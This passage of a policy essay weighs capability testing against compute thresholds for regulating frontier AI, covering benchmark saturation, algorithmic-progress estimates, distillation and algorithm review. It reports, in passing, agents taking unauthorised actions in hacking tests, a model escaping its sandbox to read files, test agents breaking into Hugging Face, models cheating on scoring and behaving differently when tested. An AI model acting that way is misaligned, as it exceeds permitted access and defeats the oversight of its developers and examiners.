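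The order improves on a compute threshold in one way, by covering models based on what they can do. If a company used a new method and very little compute to train a model that was dangerously good at hacking, the low compute would not exempt it, though the company would have to choose to take part.

### How long a test stays useful

Larks's yearly calendar depends on tests designed for one level of model still working for the next, so a test needs room for at least a year of improvement in the models.

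AISI's narrower hacking tasks allow a rough check of this. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, the answer was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by

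2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

and the second by

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9.

So within three months, the best estimate of how much harder next year's test should be had doubled.

The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. That is about five and a half doublings, which at 4.7 months each should have taken a little over two years. But models reached the top of the set in about eight months. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, and it always completed the sixth too once AISI removed the limit.

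There were only six tasks, and AISI had timed few human experts on them, so the top of the scale was always the least certain part. AISI also says it can't yet tell whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Either would be awkward for a yearly schedule. AISI had good data and had fitted its trend carefully, but models still exceeded it within months.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of general problem-solving, rose even faster. The test consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the new model had scored 62.7%. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a danger, but a regulator relying on a similar test could not have usefully compared models in March, when all of them scored near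 zero, and would have needed to start writing a replacement six months later.

On the same day, the foundation also published a second score for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%. It used the same benchmark but a different harness, the program that presents the puzzles to the model and sends back its moves. The first harness treats all companies' models alike, while the second used features designed by OpenAI to help the model manage what information it keeps available as it works. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 80%, the choice of harness would have decided whether the model passed. A rule can name the harness in advance, but the test would then measure how the model performs in the regulator's harness, and customers may use a better one.

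Scoring can matter just as much. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. One model's result ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating, such as getting the marks without doing the intended work. AISI estimates from METR's results that the length of task models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the gap between the two results equals more than a year and a half of progress. An examiner could decide beforehand to count cheating as failure. That seems right for a programming test but less obviously right for a hacking test, since breaking into the scoring program is itself hacking.

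This only partly damages Larks's assumption. A test that every new model passes can no longer rank them, but regulators can still use it to detect a dangerous capability. "The Last Ones" showed that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended network, and that result will still hold when a better model arrives. The difficulty is that the test now detects this capability in every leading model. AISI says the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. To find out, AISI needs harder networks with monitoring and defenders who respond, which it is now building.

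Larks expected the regulator to keep updating its tests, so the plan could still work despite this. But the regulator needs a permanent team that understands attacks and models well enough to write next year's tests before knowing how good next year's models will be.

### Dangers outside the test

A good score on a fixed test gives no reassurance about dangers the test doesn't cover. The American order, for example, defines a covered model by its hacking ability, so it could exclude a model that is unexpectedly good at designing pathogens. Tests can also miss a danger when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

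Examiners sometimes find such dangers anyway, by watching what a model does as well as scoring it. In the summer of 2026, AISI was running hacking tests on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Some of these agents, powered by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took actions that AISI had not authorised, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI identified no real-world harm. A count of completed steps would not have revealed this behaviour, because an agent can complete a step in a permitted or a forbidden way. Somebody had to read the record and recognise the problem. This work by a public body was closer to the open-ended judgement that Larks doubted regulators could exercise than to marking an exam.

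### Testing without knowing the algorithm

The best reason to rely on tests is that the examiner doesn't have to understand how a model works. AISI can score an attack on "The Last Ones" using the simulated network and a record of which steps the model completed, without knowing how many parameters the model has, what data it learnt from or whether its makers invented a new training method.

Suppose a small company finds a method that lets it train a model that is excellent at hacking with only 10²⁴ FLOP. The model would be well below every legal threshold for systemic or frontier risk, and a regulator reviewing the company's methods might not see why this one mattered. But if the model were tested on the simulated network, it would complete the attack, and the examiner would know it was dangerous without having heard of the method. Most new methods probably make a model slightly cheaper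 to train but no more dangerous, and a regulator that tests models can ignore them.

Tests can already measure abilities that companies didn't aim for. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model that it did not train specifically for hacking, and thinks any hacking skill probably comes from the model's general improvement. Its tests, which it reported alongside outside testing by AISI, still placed the model above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5 in this skill, without anyone having to predict the result from the training method.

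Good tests can therefore do part of the job that Larks thought regulators would do badly, because a regulator that can recognise a dangerous model has less need to recognise a dangerous algorithm. The doubt about judging algorithms matters less the more one trusts the tests, a connection between Larks's two assertions that the original comment doesn't mention.

The substitution works less well for methods that people apply after the test. GPT-6 Astra's second score on ARC-AGI-3 came from running the same model in a better harness. An examiner who had tested the model in the ordinary harness would have had to learn of the new one and test again to notice the improvement. A test result also applies only to the model tested, so it doesn't cover other companies' models if the method spreads to them.

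Tests also come late. By the time there is a model to test, the company has paid to train it and its staff may already be using it. The order's 30 days begin before the model goes to partners, but by then the company could have been using it for its own research for some time. If a regulator could review algorithms, it might do so before the company trains the model.

### When the examiner doesn't get the model

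Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company as saying that they "are the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only approved organisations could use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time it had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model, although it had given access to similar organisations in the United States. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reports that Anthropic declined.

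It seems fairly well established that AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1. The British government did not dispute this in its statement to IT Pro, and it fits Anthropic's announcement. As tbreak paraphrases it, the announcement limited the model to a set of American organisations while the company coordinated wider access with the US government. Anthropic had not explained its decision when IT Pro published its article, so the company may have chosen freely, responded to pressure from Washington, or some of each.

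According to Anthropic's safety report, an external partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. But AISI, a public examiner, could not test the model before release on the two simulated networks it had ready. AISI could have tested Fable 5.1 once it was on sale, since the underlying model is the same, but a poor hacking score might have shown only that Fable's stricter safeguards worked.

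On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the British government says AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release around the start of September, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless American officials had already finished testing the model.

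AISI had tests ready and staff who knew how to run them, but it had no power to demand a model. Mondaq says the Mythos 5.1 decision exposed the limits of Britain's voluntary approach, and reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to give AISI a basis in law. In August, the minister for AI had defended voluntary testing but, according to eWeek, had not ruled out a legal duty.

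A legal duty would help most with models that companies want to sell in Britain. Larks's plan could rely on companies wanting to sell in the United States, but Britain is a much smaller market, and a company might accept a delay there. A British ban on selling untested models would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, for example, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations.

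## What better algorithms do to a compute threshold

A regulator that can't get a model to test may still know roughly how much compute went into it. But the same compute produces a more capable model each year, because researchers keep finding better methods. A company can therefore stay below a fixed compute threshold while building the kind of model that legislators wanted to cover.

The rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. Call it g. A capability that costs C today will, after t years, cost

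C / g^t.

The number of years it takes for the cost to fall to a tenth is

t = 1 / log₁₀ g.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives published estimates for g ranging from 3 to 60. The table applies 3, 60 and an illustrative value of 6 to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is the compute threshold in California and New York.

| Yearly factor | Cost after one year (FLOP) | Time to fall to 10²⁵ | Time to fall to 10²⁴ |
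|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 months | 13 months |

On the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, cutting a run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would shorten it from 289 days to about three.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes two consequences. If developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below the threshold, governments have to lower it. And if the compute needed keeps falling, people can eventually train such a model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, perhaps even on a single consumer chip. A single A100, which is slower than the chips in the worked example, would need about 1,800 years at full speed for the example run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After just under seven years of progress if g is 3, or less than two if g is 60, the same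 chip could reach the same capability in one year. The formula assumes that progress stays steady and is equally fast for every capability, and a single chip may also run out of memory, so these figures are not forecasts.

A fixed threshold can also catch more models than legislators intended, because companies keep spending more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would be above Europe's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. Many would be unremarkable by then, since at a g of 3 a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 could match one that took 9 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The regulator could receive hundreds of notices but none about a dangerous model trained below the threshold.

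### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The difference between 25 months and 7 months matters a great deal to anyone setting a threshold, and much of that difference can come from what researchers choose to measure.

Estimates of algorithmic progress have to hold some capability fixed. Some measure how much compute a model needs to predict text with a given error, and others measure how much it needs to reach a given score on harder tasks such as programming. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports figures that show how much the results can differ. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the figures on 4 December 2026. In the table, pre-training loss is the error in predicting text, so lower is better. The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

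| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3 the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. A researcher would therefore find almost no progress by holding loss fixed, but a lot by holding the score fixed. Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning after pre-training, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pre-training loss. This training takes extra compute, though perhaps not much at first. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for the strongest setting of o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute that OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4o.

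Researchers also have to decide whose progress to measure. Suppose a leading company is the first to reach some capability, using 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later its own methods are five times better, so it could reach the same capability with 2 × 10²⁵. By then a smaller company has read the leader's papers, trained a model on the leader's outputs and reached that capability with 2 × 10²⁴. One researcher could correctly report that methods at the frontier had improved by a factor of 5, and another that the lowest amount of compute known to be enough for the capability had fallen by a factor of 50. A regulator worried about capabilities that nobody has seen yet needs something like the first figure, while one worried about criminals obtaining a capability that leading models already have needs something like the second.

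A company can also get more from its compute by collecting better text. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families of models whose makers did not train on other models' outputs. Gopher, from 2021, matched two families from 2023 on a test called HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of their compute, and the commenter found no algorithm in the published paper that obviously explained the gap. An estimate of g from these three families alone would imply that methods got worse over those two years. The commenter says that Claude wrote most of the comment, with a huge number of corrections, so the exact factor deserves some caution. Still, a tenfold gap is about as large as seven months of progress at the fastest estimate, or two years at the slowest.

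### How little compute a new method needs

Researchers have to run experiments to find better algorithms, so a regulator might hope to notice or limit their work by watching compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the best available evidence on how much compute those experiments take.

Barnett started with two openly released models whose developers had described their training in detail: Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. From those descriptions, and those of three earlier models they built on, he listed 36 pre-training innovations that the companies had used. For each innovation, he went back to the paper that introduced it and added up the estimated compute for every model its researchers had trained. He included the models trained for ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of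 a method at a time to see which parts matter. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave it, and got some of the compute figures by writing to the researchers.

The last column below shows how long the 10,000 chips from the worked example would take, at 40% utilisation, to run all of a paper's experiments.

| Innovation | What it is | Compute in the paper (FLOP) | Time on the example chips |
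|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The network design behind most language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 seconds |
| FlashAttention (2022) | A faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | Under 3 minutes |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | A rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data | 1.05 × 10²³ | 7 hours |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Training a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10²³ | 27 hours |

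Of the 36 innovations, multi-token prediction used the most compute, and its total was less than 4% of Europe's 10²⁵ threshold. A regulator that looked only at runs above that threshold would have missed the published experiments behind all 36.

Nine of the 36 used a number of operations that Barnett calls negligible. Most of these are ways of doing the same mathematics more efficiently. Researchers know the answer will be identical, so they don't have to train a whole model to check it, but they may need many chips for a short time to see whether the method works at scale. Researchers used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s for one method of splitting training across chips. A regulator that counted operations would have missed this work, though one that kept a register of large clusters might have known where it could happen.

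Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a strict compute limit. He tried capping total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and separately capping hardware at eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Either cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. To catch the rest by monitoring compute, a regulator would have to monitor every university department and start-up with a server, and it would still need to know what each one was computing.

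Experiments are getting larger, however. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the compute used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of about 2.1. The compute a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3, so cheaper chips can't explain all of the increase. If these trends continue to 2028, half of the innovations with non-negligible compute will take more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the typical cluster will be about as fast as 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But it would be hard to use them to spot research inside a large company, because the example cluster can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, and an experiment of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up less than 1% of that.

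Barnett's figures leave out most failed experiments, because papers rarely describe them. The full search took more compute than the figures show, so a cap on all of it might have stopped more of the research. But researchers working under a cap would waste less compute. The figures also cover only the work that introduced each method, and companies may need much larger runs to confirm that a method still works at full scale. A regulator might see those runs, but they would look like any other large training run.

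Ruling out half of the innovations could also remove more or less than half of the progress. Barnett counts each one equally, whether it saves 1% of the compute or 90%, and suggests that later research measure the savings. He covers only the pre-training of open models, which omits both the methods that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret and the reinforcement learning behind the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

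### Claude models below 10²⁶

On the day Kaplan published his figures, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithmic research.

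If this is right, the 10²⁶ threshold misses some of the leading models it was meant to cover, less than a year after California's law took effect. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started to train a single model above the threshold. A large company with one such model therefore still has to publish a safety framework. But it must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and safety tests only if that model is also above the threshold, so it could release a better model below the threshold without a report.

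McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic had counted, so "less than 10²⁶" could mean 9 × 10²⁵ or 9 × 10²⁴. The count may or may not include reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate training data. "Most" could also cover many small models and only a few leading ones.

Anthropic also has interests here. Since June 2026 it had recommended a lower threshold for large developers, and the disclosure supports that recommendation. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would presumably like to hear that it needs less compute than they thought. But McCandlish disclosed information that AI companies usually keep from competitors. He also said a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This makes his statement more credible than an ordinary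 boast, though it does not replace an audit.

In November 2026, the research non-profit METR, using internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic provided, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This fits McCandlish's account but doesn't confirm it, because a company can speed up by buying more chips as well as by finding better methods. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) shows that Anthropic removed the exact causes of the increase from the published report. McCandlish said the information was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

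McCandlish also blamed the threshold for a gap in California's law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the hack. The threshold may be the reason, but McCandlish also said that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures. The law also has a narrow definition of the incidents companies must report. It covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury and a model that deceives its own developer to get around safety controls, but it might not cover a break-in at another company, however much compute the model had used.

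### Ability that the training count leaves out

McCandlish was talking about methods that companies use during training. People can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer when they use it. Running a finished model is called inference, so researchers call this inference scaling.

A model can work through a problem in many steps before it answers, or try the same problem repeatedly. If each independent attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. This helps only if somebody can recognise a correct answer among the failures, which is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, or for a break-in that either works or doesn't, but much harder for a business plan.

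The 200-billion-parameter model from the worked example needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens, 500 attempts take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a millionth of the compute that trained the model. None of this compute counts towards the training total. An attacker with one valuable target can easily afford 500 attempts, but a company with millions of customers would find it prohibitively expensive to answer every question 500 times, so it might prefer to spend more on training.

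Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found no duties tied to inference in the European law, the revoked American order or Britain's voluntary arrangements. He suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model computes for longer in use. These figures are illustrative and weren't measured on any particular model, so they shouldn't be used to calculate how quickly thresholds lose their value. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that if a dangerous amount of inference needs a large cluster, a government that already monitors large clusters could still detect it. But he adds that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

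Distillation also lowers the compute count. For example, a large model might write a million worked solutions to programming problems, which a small model then trains on. These are often better training material than what a company can find on the internet, so the small model can learn from them with much less compute than the large one needed.

Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens, which takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and a company uses them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The training takes

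6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

The total is about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of Europe's threshold. The small model also depends on the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that trained the large one, but the European rules leave that out. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) starts from the principle that a project should count everything it spent upstream of the final system. If a company distilled its own large model, this principle would seem to put the small one over the threshold too. The principle is harder to apply when the large model belongs to a competitor, because the company may not know how much compute trained it.

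Distillation mostly helps companies catch up. The small model usually learns to do things the large one can already do, so a regulator that has tested the large model has some warning of what the small one can do. But the regulator may not know who has distilled the large model, or whether the small one has the same safeguards.

### Whether a threshold still works as a filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small models do what only large ones could before, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given size. She also found that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or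 10²⁶ over another number.

Her examples include Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These examples weaken the case for thresholds less than they first appear to. Parameter count is a poor guide to compute, and the small models were also newer, so the comparison shows how quickly newer small models can overtake an older large one. It doesn't show that a small model did something dangerous before any large one could.

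Defenders of thresholds, including Heim and Koessler and Pistillo and colleagues, want a cheap first filter that picks out models worth testing. They don't claim that compute measures danger. Many false alarms are acceptable, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because it may then get no scrutiny at all.

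The case for a filter depends on large runs usually showing new capabilities first, and there is good reason to expect that they will. If a new method makes training ten times more efficient, a company that can use 10²⁶ FLOP gets a model that would previously have taken 10²⁷. A company with only 10²⁵ FLOP gets roughly what the larger company already had. Better algorithms would spread existing capabilities to small developers, while the largest developers would still reach new ones first.

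GPT-4.5 complicates this argument. It had the lowest loss in Kaplan's table, which suggests a larger pre-training run than the others, though better methods can also lower loss. Yet o3 scored 12 points higher. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering and had not trained GPT-4.5 this way. A company may take months to apply a new method to its largest model, and during that time a smaller model that already uses it can score higher.

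But both were OpenAI models, and OpenAI has enormous amounts of compute. Nothing McCandlish disclosed suggests that a developer with little compute has reached a dangerous capability before everyone else. He said that compute remains an important basis for AI research, and his company wants the threshold lowered rather than abolished. So compute still seems to be a good way to find the companies worth watching, though it is a poorer way to decide which of their models to test.

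Hooker's criticism of the thresholds that governments chose has held up well. If McCandlish's statement is accurate, a 10²⁶ threshold misses some of the leading models, which is the error its defenders most need to avoid. The evidence against Europe's 10²⁵ threshold is weaker, because a model can be well below 10²⁶ and still above 10²⁵, and McCandlish didn't say that any leading Claude model was below 10²⁵. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to match a model trained just under 10²⁶ would fall to 10²⁵ in about two years. Anthropic also believes its methods are already better than its competitors'.

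Counting reinforcement learning, as Europe and California do, only partly solves the problem. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training began at 10% of pre-training, it would catch up within about four to seven months at those rates. A regulator that counted both would see the total rise. But a company that gets more capability from each operation can keep its total below the threshold, and the count would then give the regulator no reason to test the model.

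## Deciding whether a new algorithm needs review

If the compute count gives a regulator no reason to test a model, the regulator could look for the new method instead. Larks doubted that regulators could do this. AI companies change their training programs all the time, and most of the changes don't matter outside the company. Somebody would have to pick out the few that deserve a review, early enough for the review to be useful.

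### From a change in the code to a decision

Suppose an engineer changes twelve lines of the program that trains a company's models. In a small trial, the new version reaches the same error as the old one with 5% less compute. Deciding whether the change needs review takes six steps.

1. Learn that the change exists. It sits in private code, perhaps under a dull name. The regulator lacks information, and it needs legal authority to get it.
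2. Understand it. A reviewer has to know what the rest of the program does with those twelve lines. This takes expertise, and it goes much faster with the engineer's notes.
3. Tell whether the method is new or an old one under another name. This takes expertise of a scholarly kind, because the reviewer has to know what other researchers have already published.
4. Predict its effect at full scale. The 5% saving might vanish in the company's largest run or grow to 50%. This looks like a matter of expertise, but the missing fact may be one that nobody has until somebody does the run.
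5. Link the effect to a danger. A model that predicts text more cheaply is not dangerous for that reason, so the reviewer has to guess which abilities will improve. The whole field lacks expertise here.
6. Decide before the method spreads. This takes speed, and the authority to make the company wait.

A regulator might be tempted to stop at the third step and review whatever is new. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, give a good reason not to. They had AI models design experiments for eight research tasks while a separate AI model wrote the code, and compared the results with those of 24 human experts. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, got as far as the best expert on each task with less than half the compute, on average. (The estimate is 2.3 times the expert's efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.)

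Jaffe and Sherburn then had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the AI-designed solutions by originality. Some solutions adjusted a known recipe, others combined known parts, and a few changed the structure of a known part. Neither these solutions nor the human experts' contained a part that was new to the literature. A regulator that reviewed only solutions with new parts would have reviewed none of them, even though the best AI model got more than twice as much from each hour of computing as the experts did.

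### Four methods and how people came to recognise them

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Most language programs at the time used recurrent networks, of which the LSTM (long short-term memory) was the best known. Recurrent networks read a text one token after another. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, so the chips don't have to finish one token before starting the next.

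The researchers published the whole design. They had tried it mainly on translation, and Barnett notes that they trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips. Experts recognised early that the design was new. In comments published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper (now NeurIPS), a reviewer called the approach "quite strikingly different" and praised its efficient training and its translations.

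A good regulator could therefore have taken the first three steps in 2017. It could not have completed the fourth and fifth, because translation scores did not indicate that larger transformers would one day write software or break into computer networks. The design's wider importance became clear over about three years, as OpenAI and others trained increasingly large transformers, up to GPT-3 in 2020. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and adds that this may be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute.

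Google itself was slow to recognize the transformer's value. Advisor Perspectives' *AI superstars that Google lost* (2023) partly attributes this to the company's size. Former employees told the columnist that, when they were creating the transformer, ideas needed approval from several layers of management.

The same conference in 2017 also published a paper on capsule networks by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, and two colleagues at Google. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that represents a part of an object and its position, and the researchers hoped that a network of capsules would recognise familiar objects from unfamiliar angles. The design did very well on small images of handwritten digits, and journalists wrote about it as a possible successor to the usual image-recognition networks, but it never replaced them.

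A regulator at that conference would have seen two papers from the same company, both open and both tested at small scale. The one with the more famous author led to little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of the numerous variations researchers proposed on the LSTM also brought little benefit.

With a fixed amount of compute, a company can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended making the model about 5.5 times bigger and the training text only 1.8 times longer when compute rose tenfold. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that it was better to increase both equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold rise.

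DeepMind also tested the new rule at full size by training a model called Chinchilla, which beat a model four times its size that had taken about the same compute to train. Other researchers could therefore see within months that the result mattered. But a regulator looking for new algorithms might not have counted the rule as one, because the program stays the same and only the model's size and the amount of training data change.

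The experts who made the mistake in the older rule had plenty of chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models OpenAI had tested. The two rules do about equally well at those sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 compute levels, switching to the newer rule gave the same benefit as 3.7 times as much compute. This estimate assumes that companies had been following the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

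OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to think at length before answering, but kept the details secret. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and researchers had been asking models to write out their steps for years, so a list of the techniques used to train o1 would not have looked alarming.

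The results did attract attention immediately, because anyone could compare the scores. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models need much more compute to answer a question. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained it.

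An outside regulator would have failed at the first step here because it could not assess a method it hadn't heard of. It would also have had little time, since R1 came out about four months after o1 and Larks's calendar allows a regulator six months for testing alone.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The fourth step, predicting the effect at full scale, defeated people who had everything else they needed. Gundlach and colleagues offer an explanation. They describe the value of a new method by a function f(C), defined so that the new method needs only

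C / f(C)

operations to match what the old method does with C. If f(C) is 2 at every size, the method always halves the compute, and a small trial gives the right answer. But f(C) may change with C.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs with up to about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes larger runs. They estimated the factor at about 77 for the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, they got 352, even for an older style of transformer trained by the older rule for dividing compute.

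Most of the other changes they tried, such as different ways of adjusting the parameters during training, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, usually less than half. The transformer and the better division of compute account for 88% of the total gain they reconstruct for 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale so that successive multipliers add. The larger figures are extrapolated from very small models, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that they are sensitive to the exact slope for LSTMs.

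An invented example shows what this does to a reviewer. Method A makes training 1.5 times as efficient at every size. Method B has a gain of

f(C) = (C / 10¹⁸)^0.2.

| Compute for the old method (FLOP) | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10²² | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.5 | 25 |

A reviewer who ran one trial at 10¹⁸ FLOP would approve B because it seemed useless, and might send A for review. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, B is worse than the method it replaces. Yet B would need only a twenty-fifth of the compute to match a run of the old method at Europe's threshold for systemic risk. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that a method could reduce performance at small scales and still improve it greatly at large ones.

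The reviewer could do better by testing B at several sizes and watching the gain rise. Testing both the old method and B at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP would take at most about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations in total, or less than a minute on the 10,000 chips from the worked example. A regulator with a modest computing budget could therefore run this test if it had the code.

A regulator that tested a new algorithm at 10²⁰ operations would still have to assume that the gain keeps rising in the same way up to 10²⁵, which is a hundred thousand times more compute. OpenAI's researchers made a similar assumption in 2020 and got the wrong scaling rule. The result also depends on the settings used in the test. Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent, an old and simple way of adjusting parameters, was much worse for transformers than a newer method called Adam. Gundlach and colleagues cite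 later work that found only a very small difference with the right settings. A reviewer who tried an unfamiliar method for a week might well dismiss it because they hadn't found the right settings.

### How well experts predict results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this kind of foresight directly. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. For each pair, they had results from an experiment comparing the two ideas on at least three benchmarks. The task was to read descriptions of both ideas, without the results, and predict which had worked better.

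Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs about language models, with five researchers for each of five topics. About two thirds had published on the topic they judged. The majority view of the five was right on 48.9% of the pairs, slightly below chance. Even choosing the best expert for each topic after seeing the answers raised the figure only to 60.0%. Wen and colleagues found that mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled the experts.

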